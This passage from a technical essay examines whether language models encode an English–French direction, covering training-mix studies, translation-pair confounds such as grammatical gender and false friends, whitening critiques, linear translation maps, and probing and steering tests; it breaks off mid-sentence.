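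| English share | French share | Ratio | Natural log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 36 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 7.5% | 9.3 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 |

Harrasse and colleagues analyzed the models with cross-layer transcoders, which work like sparse autoencoders but also track how a feature in one layer affects later layers. In the 12-layer models, the middle layers shared many features across languages at every mix, as did those of a model trained without any English. This suggests that shared representations don't require a dominant language.

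A few features in the late layers were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Dominant languages had fewer of these features. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer because it serves as a default output language. If so, the step from English to French in an English-heavy model would partly be a step away from the default. The language features were mostly inactive at the beginning of a text, where the language is still unclear. A model should also rely most on the base rate there, but Harrasse and colleagues did not measure the log-odds at that point.

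*CroissantLLM* provides a larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters. It was trained on three trillion tokens, with as much English as French, so the log of the ratio is zero. Its developers also released dozens of checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, covering different sizes, training mixes and stages of training. They had collected 303 billion tokens of French text, about a fifth of what an equal share required, so they had to repeat it.

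None of these studies computes an English–French direction from word pairs, and none of the work discussed here compares that direction across models trained on different proportions of English and French text. The models by Harrasse and colleagues are well suited to this comparison because they are public and use the same tokenizer, so researchers could use exactly the same word list in each.

Researchers could compute the causal inner product between the English–French direction and a frequency direction within each model, then compare the results across models. A change of coordinates does not affect this inner product. They could not use the cosine between directions from two models, because each model has its own coordinates. If the English–French direction contains a frequency component, the inner product should shrink as the ratio falls from 36 to 1. If the base rate is in the context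 vectors instead, the inner product should stay about the same. This test would miss a component that is specific to the share of French and perpendicular to the frequency direction.

The comparison would also have to separate the share of French from the amount. The 12-layer models each trained on 3.55 billion tokens, of which about 89 million were French for the model with 90% English and about 710 million for the balanced one. The balanced model's French vectors may differ only because they had more training. Training the English-heavy model on eight times as much text would match the balanced model's amount of French while keeping the English-to-French ratio at 36 to 1.

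## Words that do not translate one for one

Even if a model had learned from equal amounts of English and French text, a translation pair would isolate language only if its two words differed only in language. "King" and "roi" nearly meet this condition, but many other pairs differ more, because English and French divide up meanings differently and French grammar marks distinctions that English leaves out.

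### How translations differ from the original

Some French words have several unrelated meanings. Park and colleagues translate "est" as "east", but in French text it far more often means "is". The pair therefore mostly compares a compass point with a verb. Separate tokens for English and French would not help, since both meanings are French. Other French words have related meanings that English expresses with separate words, such as "fille" (girl or daughter) and "femme" (woman or wife).

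The reverse happens with "you". French speakers say "tu" to one person they know well, and "vous" to a stranger or to several people. Suppose a share q of the uses of "you" correspond to "tu" and the rest to "vous". Let r be the step from "vous" to "tu" and ℓ the language step. If the vector for "you" is a weighted mix of its two uses, then

γ(tu) − γ(you) = ℓ + (1 − q) r

γ(vous) − γ(you) = ℓ − q r

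Averaging the two pairs with weights q and 1 − q leaves only ℓ, because the r terms cancel. A list that includes only "vous" keeps the term −q r, which is a step toward formality and the plural. The same applies to "the", which translates as "le", "la" or "les" depending on the noun's gender and number.

One pronoun has little effect on a list of 46 pairs, but adjectives and verbs have the same problem. "Exceptional" has four French forms, for masculine and feminine, singular and plural. "Speak" is the infinitive, the imperative and most of the present tense, while "parler" is only the infinitive.

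False friends are words in two languages that look alike but differ in meaning. The French "librairie" resembles "library" but means a bookshop, so pairing the two changes the meaning as well as the language. Good translators seldom make this mistake.

Differences in register, or level of formality, are easier to miss because the translation is correct. Many words that English borrowed from French are now more formal than the French originals. For example, "commence" is more formal than "begin", while "commencer" is the everyday French verb. A list with many such look-alikes would pair formal English words with neutral French ones, so the average would include the change in register.

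### Which words fill the grid

"King", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show that language and sex can each change alone, which is what makes the two concepts causally separable. Other words fill the grid less well:

| Meaning | English | French masculine | French feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | king, queen | roi | reine |
| Performer | actor, actress | acteur | actrice |
| Friend | friend | ami | amie |
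| Table | table | none | table |
| Sun | sun | soleil | none |
| Possessive | his, her | son | sa |

"Friend" can refer to a man or a woman, so it has no fixed place in the grid. This violates Park and colleagues' assumption that the word alone determines a concept's value.

"Table" fails for a different reason. The French noun is feminine and has no masculine counterpart, while the English noun has no grammatical gender. This pair doesn't affect the direction because its two words are identical, but "maison", which is also feminine with no masculine counterpart, does.

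English and French both have masculine and feminine possessives, but "his" and "her" depend on the owner, while "son" and "sa" depend on the noun that follows. "Sa maison" can therefore mean "his house" or "her house". Going from "her" to "sa" changes what the gender refers to as well as the language.

These cases involve two kinds of gender. Social gender here means whether a word refers to a man or a woman. Grammatical gender is the noun class that determines the form of articles and adjectives. The two agree for "roi" (king) and "reine" (queen), but "sentinelle" (sentry) is feminine even when the sentry is a man.

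Park and colleagues' male–female direction comes from 11 English pairs such as "actor" and "actress", so it represents social gender. Even if it is perpendicular to the English–French direction, a direction for grammatical gender might not be. They also assume that a random word's language reveals little about its other properties. This is more plausible for social gender than for grammatical gender, because a grammatically feminine noun can't be English.

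Language and grammatical gender are therefore not causally separable, and the theory does not predict that their directions are perpendicular. One of Park and colleagues' proofs relies on choosing among four words such as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", and no such set exists for "table" or "house".

Grammatical gender can affect a pair's log-odds. After "Il habite une grande", the model should strongly prefer "maison" to "house". "Il habite un grand" is just as French, but "maison" doesn't agree with the masculine article and adjective, so the preference should be weaker. The difference vector therefore responds to gender as well as language.

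### How word2word finds translations

Choe, Park and Kim (2019) built the *word2word* dictionary from translated film and television subtitles, including 41.8 million English–French sentence pairs. (Choe also co-wrote the linear representation paper.) The subtitles are matched by sentence, not by word.

The simplest way to find an English word's translation is to choose the French word that appears most often in translations of sentences containing the English word. This favors common words like "de" and "la". Dividing each French word's count by its overall frequency removes that advantage but favors rare words too much. Neither method determines whether "pomme" in "jus de pomme" translates "apple" or "juice".

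Choe and colleagues therefore tested how much an English word x helps to predict a French word y once another English word x′ in the sentence is known. For each x′, they define

effect = P(y | x, x′) − P(y | x′)

In an invented example, "la" appears in 50% of the translations of sentences with "the", and in 52% when the sentence also contains "apple". The effect of "apple" on "la" is only 0.02. "Pomme" appears in 0.1% of the translations of sentences with "the", and in 80% when the sentence also contains "apple", so the effect of "apple" on "pomme" is about 0.80. The final score averages such effects over the words that appear with "apple", giving more weight to those that appear with it more often.

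The test of the three methods used 1,500 English words from an existing dictionary. The first-ranked French translation was in that dictionary for 18.7% of the words with simple counting, 73.9% after the frequency correction and 83.6% with the final method. From French to English, the final method scored 80.7%.

Each entry lists up to ten translations in order. The first four for "exceptional" are "exceptionnel", "exceptionnelle", "exceptionnels" and "exceptionnelles". For "taule", a slang word for prison, the first is "slammer", which is also slang, and the fifth is "prison". The first translation of "whether" is "plaise", a form of the verb "to please". This pairing probably comes from the phrase "que ça te plaise ou non" (whether you like it or not).

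Park and colleagues keep a pair only if each word is the other's top-ranked translation. This filter leaves at most one of the four forms of "exceptionnel". It would also remove the pair "east" and "est" if the top-ranked translation of "est" is "is". But "whether" and "plaise" could pass, because the phrase that links them does so in both directions. Names such as "Hobbs" can also pass, and the filter doesn't account for grammatical gender.

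They do not report applying this filter to the 46 pairs that define their direction. Marinov and colleagues, who base their English–French direction on word2word pairs, mention only the single-token filter.

### Errors and names in bilingual dictionaries

The dictionary that Choe and colleagues tested against is part of MUSE, a collection of 110 bilingual dictionaries that Facebook researchers generated automatically. For *Lost in Evaluation* (2019), Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard had fluent speakers label the MUSE test dictionaries between English and German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi. In the dictionaries into English, an average of 24.9% of the entries were proper names. Nearly all the entries they removed were names, and less than 1% were clearly invalid pairs.

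Translations missing from the dictionary were a bigger problem. One check covered 125 English words for which one program's Bulgarian translation was in the dictionary and another program's was not. In 54% of these cases, the second program had produced a valid but unlisted form of the word, such as a feminine instead of a masculine one. In another 19%, the dictionary lacked a synonym or a meaning. Only the remaining 27% were real differences in quality.

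*A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) reports a similar check of 200 supposed errors in English–Chinese translation. In 25.5% of them, the program's translation was correct but missing from the dictionary, and in 3.5% the dictionary's answer was wrong.

Neither check covered French, but both suggest that automatic dictionaries contain few outright mistranslations. The 83.6% for word2word probably understates its accuracy on ordinary words for the same reason, though easy names could inflate the figure. Names are mostly harmless for the English–French direction because many, like "Hobbs", are spelled the same in both languages.

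Missing forms matter more because they leave a biased selection. In *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019) examined 12 MUSE dictionaries that translate among French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. On average, the dictionaries covered 53% of a noun's forms, 37% of an adjective's and 3% of a verb's, and most words appeared in only one form. The researchers left English out of their own dictionaries because it has so few inflections that its words do not map cleanly onto Romance ones.

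If the form that remains is usually the dictionary form, most French adjectives will be masculine singular and most verbs will be infinitives. Each translation would be correct, but the list would favor forms that English does not mark.

### How closely meanings align

A correct translation can still have different associations from the original word. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured this for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using word vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. For each word, they translated its 100 nearest neighbors among the translatable words and tested whether the translations were similarly close to the word's own translation. The score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions.

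"Beautiful" and "beau" align poorly. The closest English neighbors of "beautiful" are "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51, but the similarities between their French translations and "beau" are only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The nearest neighbors of "beau" include "frère" (brother) and "père" (father), probably because "beau-frère" means brother-in-law and "beau-père" father-in-law. Thompson and colleagues also point to "neuf", which means both "nine" and "new" and aligns less well than other number words.

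Across all the languages, words for numbers, time and close relatives aligned best, and the top words scored between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" 0.12. Prepositions, conjunctions and verbs aligned less well than nouns on average.

When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using vectors from two different collections of text, the average score was only 0.53. Much of the gap between 0.37 and a perfect score of 1 is therefore due to the texts and the method, so these scores are not percentages of shared meaning. They also correlated only moderately with people's ratings of translations, at 0.33 for Dutch–English and 0.29 for Japanese–English. But they do measure something real, since languages of more similar cultures aligned better even after controlling for geography and shared history.

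*Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives English–French scores of 0.94 for "Friday" and "vendredi" and 0.5 for "worker" and "ouvrier". The paper used 40 neighbors and counted only those that appeared in both languages. About half the neighbors of "worker" and "ouvrier" appeared in only one language, so the score of 0.5 leaves out much of the difference between them. Neither score can be compared with those from 2020.

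The evidence is mixed on whether concrete words make better pairs. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between concreteness and alignment. But *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones across 35 languages.

Weekdays and months align very well but lose their capitals in French, so choosing pairs by alignment alone would bring back an earlier problem. The number words from "deux" (two) to "seize" (sixteen) are better because they have no accents, capitals or grammatical gender in French. There are only 15 of them, though, and "neuf", "six" and "seize" have other uses in French or English.

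### Scattered and systematic mismatches

How much these mismatches change the average depends on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose 5 of 46 pairs are bad translations, and each adds a vector that is twice as long as the language step, perpendicular to it, and unrelated to the other four. Together they shift the average by about 2√5/46, or 0.10 of a language step. A difference half as long as the language step but identical in every pair shifts the average by 0.5 of a language step.

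| Mismatch | Angle with 46 pairs | Angle with 460 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors in about 11% of pairs | 6° | 2° |
| The same smaller difference in every pair | 27° | 27° |

A few mistranslations therefore matter less than a small bias across the whole list. "Est" and "librairie" are probably isolated cases, but infinitives, masculine adjectives and a shift in register could be systematic.

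Grammatical gender may be either, even though every French noun has one. Let m and f be the vectors that masculine and feminine gender add to a French noun. If a share s of the French nouns on a list is feminine, gender adds on average

(1 − s) m + s f = (m + f)/2 + (s − ½)(f − m)

The second term is zero when half the nouns are feminine. The first term is what masculine and feminine nouns have in common, and changing the proportion of each gender does not remove it. If the model represents the genders as exact opposites, m + f is zero and a balanced list removes gender completely. If both genders also share a component that marks a noun as having a gender, that component stays in the average.

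Adjectives can upset the balance between masculine and feminine words. If a list of 46 pairs has 10 adjectives, all masculine, and equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns, the adjectives add (10/46) × (m − f)/2 to the average, or about 0.11 of the step from feminine to masculine. This assumes that gender has the same effect on adjectives as on nouns.

Researchers could estimate these parts by averaging the pairs separately for masculine nouns, feminine nouns, and adverbs such as "often" and "souvent", which have no gender. The difference between the two noun averages estimates m − f. Subtracting the adverb average from the midpoint of the two noun averages estimates (m + f)/2, plus any other difference between nouns and adverbs in the step to French. By the criterion used for accents, a shared gender component would be a confound in a direction meant for all words, because "souvent"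 is French but lacks that component. In a direction meant only for nouns, the component would be hard to separate from French, because every French noun has a gender.

Marinov and colleagues report consistent results across language pairs and models. This is good evidence that scattered errors are not a serious problem, since a direction can still be found despite a few bad pairs. It is weaker evidence against systematic mismatches, because testing more models with pairs from the same dictionary repeats any bias in that dictionary.

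Consistent results across languages could still reflect grammatical gender. Of Park and colleagues' eight languages, only English lacks grammatical gender on ordinary nouns, so translating a noun from English into any of the others adds it. Between French and Spanish, a noun's gender can change in either direction or stay the same. Their example pair, "année" and "año" (year), goes from feminine to masculine, and a list could balance it with pairs that go from masculine to feminine.

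## How directions between several languages relate

If part of the English–French direction represents French, that part should also appear in the directions for other pairs that include French, but not in those for pairs without it. Park and colleagues found roughly this pattern in LLaMA-2 when they used the causal inner product. The English–French direction overlapped strongly with the French–German and French–Spanish directions and was nearly perpendicular to the German–Spanish one. Under the ordinary dot product, it hardly overlapped with any of the three.

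The theory of causal separability does not predict these results. No word can be both French on the English–French scale and Spanish on the German–Spanish scale, so these two concepts are not causally separable, even though they have no language in common. To predict the angles, we need an additional assumption about how a model represents each language.

### The expected angles

Suppose each language has its own vector, written e, f, g and s for English, French, German and Spanish. Let all four have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. The English–French direction is then f − e and the French–German direction is g − f, before normalization. Their inner product is

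(f − e) · (g − f) = f·g − f·f − e·g + e·f = −1

Both differences have length √2, so the cosine is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. For English–French and German–Spanish, (f − e) · (s − g) multiplies only perpendicular vectors, so the cosine is zero. The same calculation gives the cosines for all of Park and colleagues' language pairs:

| | French–German | French–Spanish | German–Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
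| English–French | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| French–German | | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| French–Spanish | | | 0.5 |

The signs depend only on the order in which each pair names its languages, and the heatmap's absolute values do not show them.

The overlaps are less surprising than they look, because each direction runs from the center of one word list to the center of another. If researchers used the same French words in both pairs, the English, French and German centers would form a triangle. A triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, so the three directions can't all be perpendicular. If the sides are equal, each angle is 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 1/2. Any three word lists with equally distant centers would give this result, even lists of verbs, colors and first names.

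The overlaps under the ordinary dot product might be small because the French vector is short. If it were a third as long as the others, the cosine between English–French and French–German would be only −0.1. Another possible cause is that quirks of individual words account for most of each direction's length under the ordinary dot product, and that the causal inner product reduces their influence.

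### Bundles of properties and repeated words

Properties typical of each language's words can produce the same angles. Let f be the sum of everything typical of the French words on a list, such as their accents, their lower-case months and their rarity in the training data, and define e, g and s in the same way for the other languages. If these sums are equally long and perpendicular, the cosines between differences such as f − e are the same as those in the table. We therefore cannot tell from the pattern whether a model represents languages or only their typical properties.

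Properties that several languages share change the angles. Suppose French, German and Spanish tokens are all rarer than English ones, and that this adds the same vector r, of length 1 and perpendicular to the other vectors, to f, g and s. Then r cancels in French–German but not in English–French, which becomes f + r − e. The cosine between French–German and English–French changes from −0.50 to −0.41, and the cosine between English–French and English–German rises from 0.50 to 0.67. English–French remains perpendicular to German–Spanish.

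If directions that share English overlap more than directions that share any other language, the other languages have something in common that English lacks, possibly rarity or, for nouns, grammatical gender. Park and colleagues' language pairs can't be used to test this because only one of them includes English.

The word lists can also create overlap by containing the same words. The center of a French list contains the French vector plus whatever is peculiar to the words on that list. Let ν be the squared length of this peculiar part, with the French vector's squared length as 1. Let k be the share of French words that appear in both the English–French and the French–German list. If the lists are equally long and the words' peculiarities are unrelated, the cosine is

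−(1 + kν) / (2(1 + ν))

The table compares this with lists of random words that have no language vector at all.

| Share of words in both lists, k | French words, ν = 1 | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When both language pairs use the same word list, French words and random words give the same cosine. Only lists with no words in common can show that French tokens share something. Park and colleagues used 46 word pairs for English–French and 35 each for French–German and French–Spanish, but they do not report how many French words appear in more than one list. The number may be large, because few French words are single tokens. Researchers could avoid the problem by using a different half of the French words for each direction.

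### Eight languages in three models

Marinov and colleagues published a larger comparison in June 2026. They chose the four most widely spoken Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and the four most widely spoken Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). To the resulting 28 language pairs, they added three relations that don't involve language, including male–female. They used Park and colleagues' method to compute every direction in each of their three models.

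In the leave-one-out test, male–female pairs separated most clearly from random pairs. Most language pairs separated partially, and those involving closely related or underrepresented languages separated least. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. The larger overlaps tended to occur where the languages are known to be related. We would expect this pattern if each language had its own vector and related languages had somewhat similar ones.

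French and Spanish Wikipedia passages also separated clearly along directions that include French or Spanish, and overlapped along the male–female and German–English directions. They separated to some extent along Italian–Portuguese, although that direction includes neither language. This would not happen if the language vectors were perpendicular, so French and Spanish must differ in how closely they resemble Italian and Portuguese in the model.

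Marinov and colleagues then used the directions for steering. As the strength of the added vector increased, the log-odds of the target words generally shifted the expected way, though by different amounts for different language pairs. This adds little to the leave-one-out result, because under the steering formula used for "King" and "king", the change in a pair's log-odds is the same for every text and is positive whenever the pair lines up with the direction. Generating text is a harder test because the model has to select a French word from its whole vocabulary and then continue the text. Control over generated text remained limited and depended heavily on tokenization and context.

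Marinov and colleagues' last experiment concerned language families. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) had extended the earlier theory to categories such as mammals, birds and fish. On this theory, the categories form the corners of a simplex, a shape with the fewest corners possible for its dimension, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. The broader category "animal" has a direction perpendicular to the simplex. Marinov and colleagues found the same arrangement for languages in all three models. The four Germanic languages formed a rough tetrahedron, nearly perpendicular to a direction for the whole family, and more similar languages were closer together. The team interprets this as evidence that models represent languages hierarchically.

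The researchers note that all eight languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, and that the study covered only a small range of layers, prompts and steering strengths. They recommend repeating it with texts that have the same content in every language. They also acknowledge the problem of tokens that are part of unrelated words.

### Whitening and arbitrary word lists

The strongest challenge to these findings concerns whitening, which multiplies every centered unembedding vector by Cov(γ)^(−1/2). The ordinary dot product of two difference vectors after whitening equals their causal inner product before it. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening and the large number of dimensions are enough to produce perpendicular directions and simplices. It reports a rerun of the code from the 2025 paper on categories with three changes.

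In one experiment, the critique replaced animals with emotions. The vectors for joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although opposite emotions might be expected to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each with roughly a hundred unrelated objects, also gave perpendicular directions and simplices. The animal categories still formed the same shapes when the critique replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones, so those shapes can't be evidence of what the model learned.

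If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, and its token vectors were linearly independent, whitening would place all tokens at equal distances from one another, whatever the model had learned. The centers of any three pairs with no token in common would then form an equilateral triangle. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the distances are only roughly equal. But random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

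The same reasoning applies to the language families. In thousands of dimensions, four points almost never lie in one plane, so the centers of any four word lists form a tetrahedron. Its perpendicularity to the family direction may also be automatic. If a, b, c and d are perpendicular vectors of equal length, their sum is perpendicular to every difference between them:

(a + b + c + d) · (a − b) = a·a − b·b = 0

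A family direction close to the average of its four languages would therefore be nearly perpendicular to the tetrahedron, even if the "languages" were arbitrary word lists.

The size of a simplex could still be informative. In a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, a reader reported that random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also formed simplices, but with corners closer to the center than those for animals. This makes sense because unrelated vectors partly cancel when averaged. In LLaMA-2, the average squared length of a whitened token vector is 4,096, so the center of 46 random tokens should be about √(4,096/46), or 9.4, from the center of the vocabulary. If the center of the French list were 20 away, its tokens would have something in common, though what they share could be rarity or accents.

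Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening in many dimensions can make directions nearly perpendicular, but reply that random noise would not make the exceptions follow linguistic similarity. This is a good reply to the claim that the results are only noise. It would be stronger if they had measured the correlation between the overlaps and an independent measure of linguistic distance, but they judged the pattern from heatmaps. Most of the simplex result is also still open to the objection about whitening, because they do not report simplices for random word lists. Only the finding that similar languages are closer together goes beyond what arbitrary lists would produce.

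### Shared spelling between related languages

Related languages often share exact spellings, which could produce the same exceptions. Spanish and Portuguese both use "mesa" for table, and Spanish, Portuguese and Italian all use "casa" for house. Such a word is one token with one vector, so it contributes the same vector to the center of each language's list.

Take the directions English–Spanish and French–Portuguese, which have no language in common. If the language vectors are perpendicular and no words recur, their cosine is zero. If a share m of the words on the Spanish list also appears on the Portuguese list, the cosine is

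mν / (2(1 + ν))

With 30% of the words in common and ν = 1, the cosine is 0.075, nearly five times the typical cosine between random directions in LLaMA-2. The overlap follows linguistic similarity even though the two language vectors have nothing in common. Shared tokens could also explain why French and Spanish passages separate along the Italian–Portuguese direction. Wherever the next word in a Spanish text is also Portuguese but not Italian, the model has to give a high score to a token on the Portuguese list.

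Shared vocabulary is part of what makes Spanish and Portuguese similar, and a word's membership in the vocabulary belongs to the language part of a difference vector, so this overlap is not simply an error. But it would show that the lists share tokens, not that the model represents Spanish and Portuguese as related languages.

Limited training data is another possible cause of overlap. Marinov and colleagues associate larger overlaps with poorly represented languages as well as related ones. Dutch and Swedish are related, and both probably have much less training text than English. An overlap between their directions could therefore come from their vocabulary, their grammar or vectors that had little training.

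Removing every token that appears on more than one language's list would test the effect of identical spelling. Another test would compare related languages written in different scripts. Polish and Ukrainian share much vocabulary, but Polish uses the Latin alphabet and Ukrainian the Cyrillic, so their words have no tokens in common. If their directions overlapped more than those of unrelated languages with similar amounts of training text, shared spelling could not be the reason.

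### Translation as a linear map

All these comparisons assume that going from English to French adds roughly the same vector to every word. Researchers working on word vectors have usually assumed a more flexible relationship. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues trained vectors separately for each language and used a small dictionary to learn a matrix that turned one language's vectors into the other's. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) recounts that Xing and colleagues restricted the matrix in 2015 to one that preserves lengths and angles, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. In 2018, Lample and colleagues found a way to learn the matrix without a dictionary.

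With a matrix M and a shift b, the relationship is

γ(French word) ≈ M γ(English word) + b

Adding one vector is the special case in which M is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings* that a map is linear if and only if it preserves analogies, so that equal differences between words in one language remain equal in the other. In tests on twelve languages, a linear map fitted better when both sets of word vectors encoded analogies well, with rank correlations from 0.58 to 0.96.

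Before fitting M, researchers often subtract each language's average vector, which removes the shift. This also removes the difference between the average French and average English vectors, which defines the English–French direction. They then fit M to what remains.

If the general formula holds, the difference vector of pair i is

dᵢ = (M − I) γ(eᵢ) + b

where eᵢ is the English word and I is the identity matrix. Unless M equals I, the step to French depends on the word. A small example in two dimensions shows what the average can miss. Place four English words at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and rotate each by 90 degrees to get its French translation. Every word moves by √2, but the average difference is zero. A list with only the first two words gives the direction (−1, 0), while a list with the last two gives (1, 0). The two lists give opposite directions, although every translation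 is perfect and the words differ in nothing else.

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, provide evidence that a shift is not enough inside a single model. They asked eight models whether 1,500 claims were true, in English and seven other languages, and the models did better in English. They then moved each language's internal vectors toward the English ones at up to three layers, using a shift, a rotation or both. Together, the two closed 75% of the gap to English on average. The shift alone achieved 43% of the full improvement and the rotation alone 74%. (The percentages overlap, so they do not add up to 100.)

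The problem appears in a simple example, where a model classifies claims as true or false by the first coordinate of a vector. In English, true claims are at 2 on this coordinate and false ones are at −2. In Arabic, true and false claims differ only on the second coordinate. Subtracting the Arabic average and adding the English one shifts every Arabic claim by the same amount, so the first coordinate still cannot separate true from false. Rotating the Arabic vectors by 90 degrees moves the difference to the first coordinate.

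A rotation should fit better than a shift because it has many more adjustable numbers, about 4.7 million compared with 3,072 at the smallest vector size tested. The comparison is still meaningful because the improvement was measured on claims not used for fitting, and because an unconstrained linear map, which has even more adjustable numbers, did worse than no correction. But the experiments did not include French, and they tested judgments of truth made from vectors inside the model. A rotation that helps with that task might not describe how "house" relates to "maison" among the unembedding vectors.

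Rotations between separate models are weaker evidence. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had each learned only one language. Its similarity measure ignores rotations and equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same shape. For English and French, it was 0.86 for translated sentences and 0.24 for mismatched ones. A single rotation was enough to align the vectors of two models. This suggests that models trained on English and French text learn similar relationships between meanings. But each model has its own arbitrary coordinates, so aligning even two English models would require some rotation. The result does not show that a bilingual model rotates one language relative to the other.

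Park and colleagues' word lists could help to distinguish a shift from a more general map. Subtracting one French word from another cancels b, which leaves

γ(roi) − γ(maison) ≈ M (γ(king) − γ(house))

If translation adds the same vector to every word, the difference between the vectors for two French words should be nearly the same as the difference between the vectors for their English counterparts. If M is a rotation, the two differences should have similar lengths but point in different directions. The 46 pairs allow 1,035 such comparisons, but noise in individual words would also make the directions differ.

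To tell a rotation from noise, researchers would have to fit it to some translation pairs and test it on others. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) did this for two models with 768-dimensional vectors, fitting a rotation to 194 French–English pairs of single tokens and testing it on another 48. In LLaMA-2, 46 pairs are too few to determine a rotation in 4,096 dimensions, and researchers can extend the list only so far because few French words are single tokens.

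## Probing and steering language in whole sentences

Most of the evidence so far comes from the vectors of single words. To continue a French text, a model has to give high scores to French words throughout, so its context vectors must carry information about the text's language. Researchers have tested whether the English–French direction matches this information by using the direction to identify the language of a passage and by comparing it with directions computed from whole passages. Other studies look for language directions in the model's internal vectors without using word pairs.

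### Reading the language of Wikipedia passages

Park and colleagues tested their directions as probes on passages from Wikipedia. In the main text, the French–Spanish direction separates French passages from Spanish ones, while the male–female direction does not. An appendix repeats the test with 209 English and 231 French passages, each of which stops just before a word from a translation pair. A passage's score is the dot product λ · γ̄, which should be negative for English and positive for French. The paper presents the results as histograms and does not report an accuracy for any direction.

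The objection about whitening does not apply to this test, because the score is the same in any coordinates. The causal inner product only multiplies all the scores by the same factor.

The passages are not translations of each other, so they differ in topic as well as language. This would be a serious flaw in training data for a probe, which could learn to recognize the topics. It matters less here because Park and colleagues fixed the direction in advance, using word lists whose topics mostly cancel.

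A bigger weakness is that the next word always comes from a translation pair. Before "maison", the context vector should have a positive dot product with γ(maison) − γ(house), and the leave-one-out test showed that such difference vectors tend to line up with the direction. We would therefore expect the direction to separate French passages from English ones, regardless of what the difference vectors have in common. Even a direction that captured only accents, lower case and rarity would probably separate them, since French text raises the scores of tokens with these properties.

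The appendix also projects the English and French passages onto the other 26 directions, but Park and colleagues do not discuss those results. The direction for frequent and infrequent synonyms could be informative. If French passages scored higher on it, French text would be raising the scores of rare English synonyms relative to common ones, such as "terrible" relative to "bad". The abstract reading gives no reason to expect this.

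### What the steering plots measure

Park and colleagues also added each of their 27 steering vectors to the context vectors of 15 English prompts, such as "Long live the". ChatGPT-4 wrote the prompts, and the researchers kept only those for which "king" was the most likely next word. Every plot shows the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king". Because no plot includes "roi", the results for the English–French vector can show only whether it leaves sex and capitalization unchanged, not whether it switches the next word to French.

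A plot of "roi" against "king" would add little to the leave-one-out test, as is true of Marinov and colleagues' log-odds. If the pair's projection onto the direction were 10, the highest strength in the plots (0.4) would raise the log-odds by 4, which would multiply the odds of "roi" over "king" by about 55. If the log-odds started at −9.2, as in the earlier example with "house" and "maison", "king" would still be about 180 times as likely as "roi".

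Even at a higher steering strength, "Long live the roi" would still be an English phrase with one French noun. To test whether steering changes the language, researchers have to let the model keep writing after that word, as Marinov and colleagues did with limited success.

### Directions from translated passages

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) used translated passages, which keep the topic the same across languages. They wanted to explain why training produces linear representations. Training uses gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a model's numbers step by step to improve its predictions. In a simplified model of next-word prediction, they proved that gradient descent makes the difference between two contexts that disagree in one concept point the same way as the difference between two words that disagree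 in that concept. The difference between an English passage and its French translation should therefore point in roughly the same direction as the difference between "house" and "maison".

They tested this in LLaMA-2-7B with OPUS Books, a collection of translated books that pairs sentences such as "I hesitated for a moment." and "J'hésitai une seconde." For each of the four language pairs Park and colleagues had studied, they drew 150 random samples and dropped those with fewer than 20 or more than 150 tokens. They averaged the differences between the context vectors, then computed the cosine between this average and each of the 27 word-pair directions.

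For all four language pairs, the matching word-pair direction had a relatively high cosine. Directions for related language pairs had cosines almost as high, and unrelated directions had low ones. Jiang and colleagues show these cosines only as bar charts of absolute values. They say the cosines are lower than in their simulations, where the averages were between 0.97 and 0.99, and that an abstract concept may not fit into a single dimension.

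This is better evidence than the Wikipedia test gave that the word-pair direction is related to the language of a text, because the passages in each pair share a topic and the next word does not have to come from a word list. But French passages still have more accents and more tokens per word, and they still make the model favor tokens that are rare in its training data. The word pairs differ in some of the same ways, so the two directions could agree partly because of these shared confounds. Novels also add a confound, since "hésitai" is in a past tense that modern French uses mainly in literature, while "hesitated" is ordinary English.

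The size of an ordinary cosine between a context vector and an unembedding vector is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. A correlation avoids this problem. Let δ be the average French context vector minus the average English one. Going from English to French then changes the score of token y by δ · γ(y), and the token's position along the English–French direction is ⟨γ̄, γ(y)⟩. Over the whole vocabulary, these two numbers have the correlation

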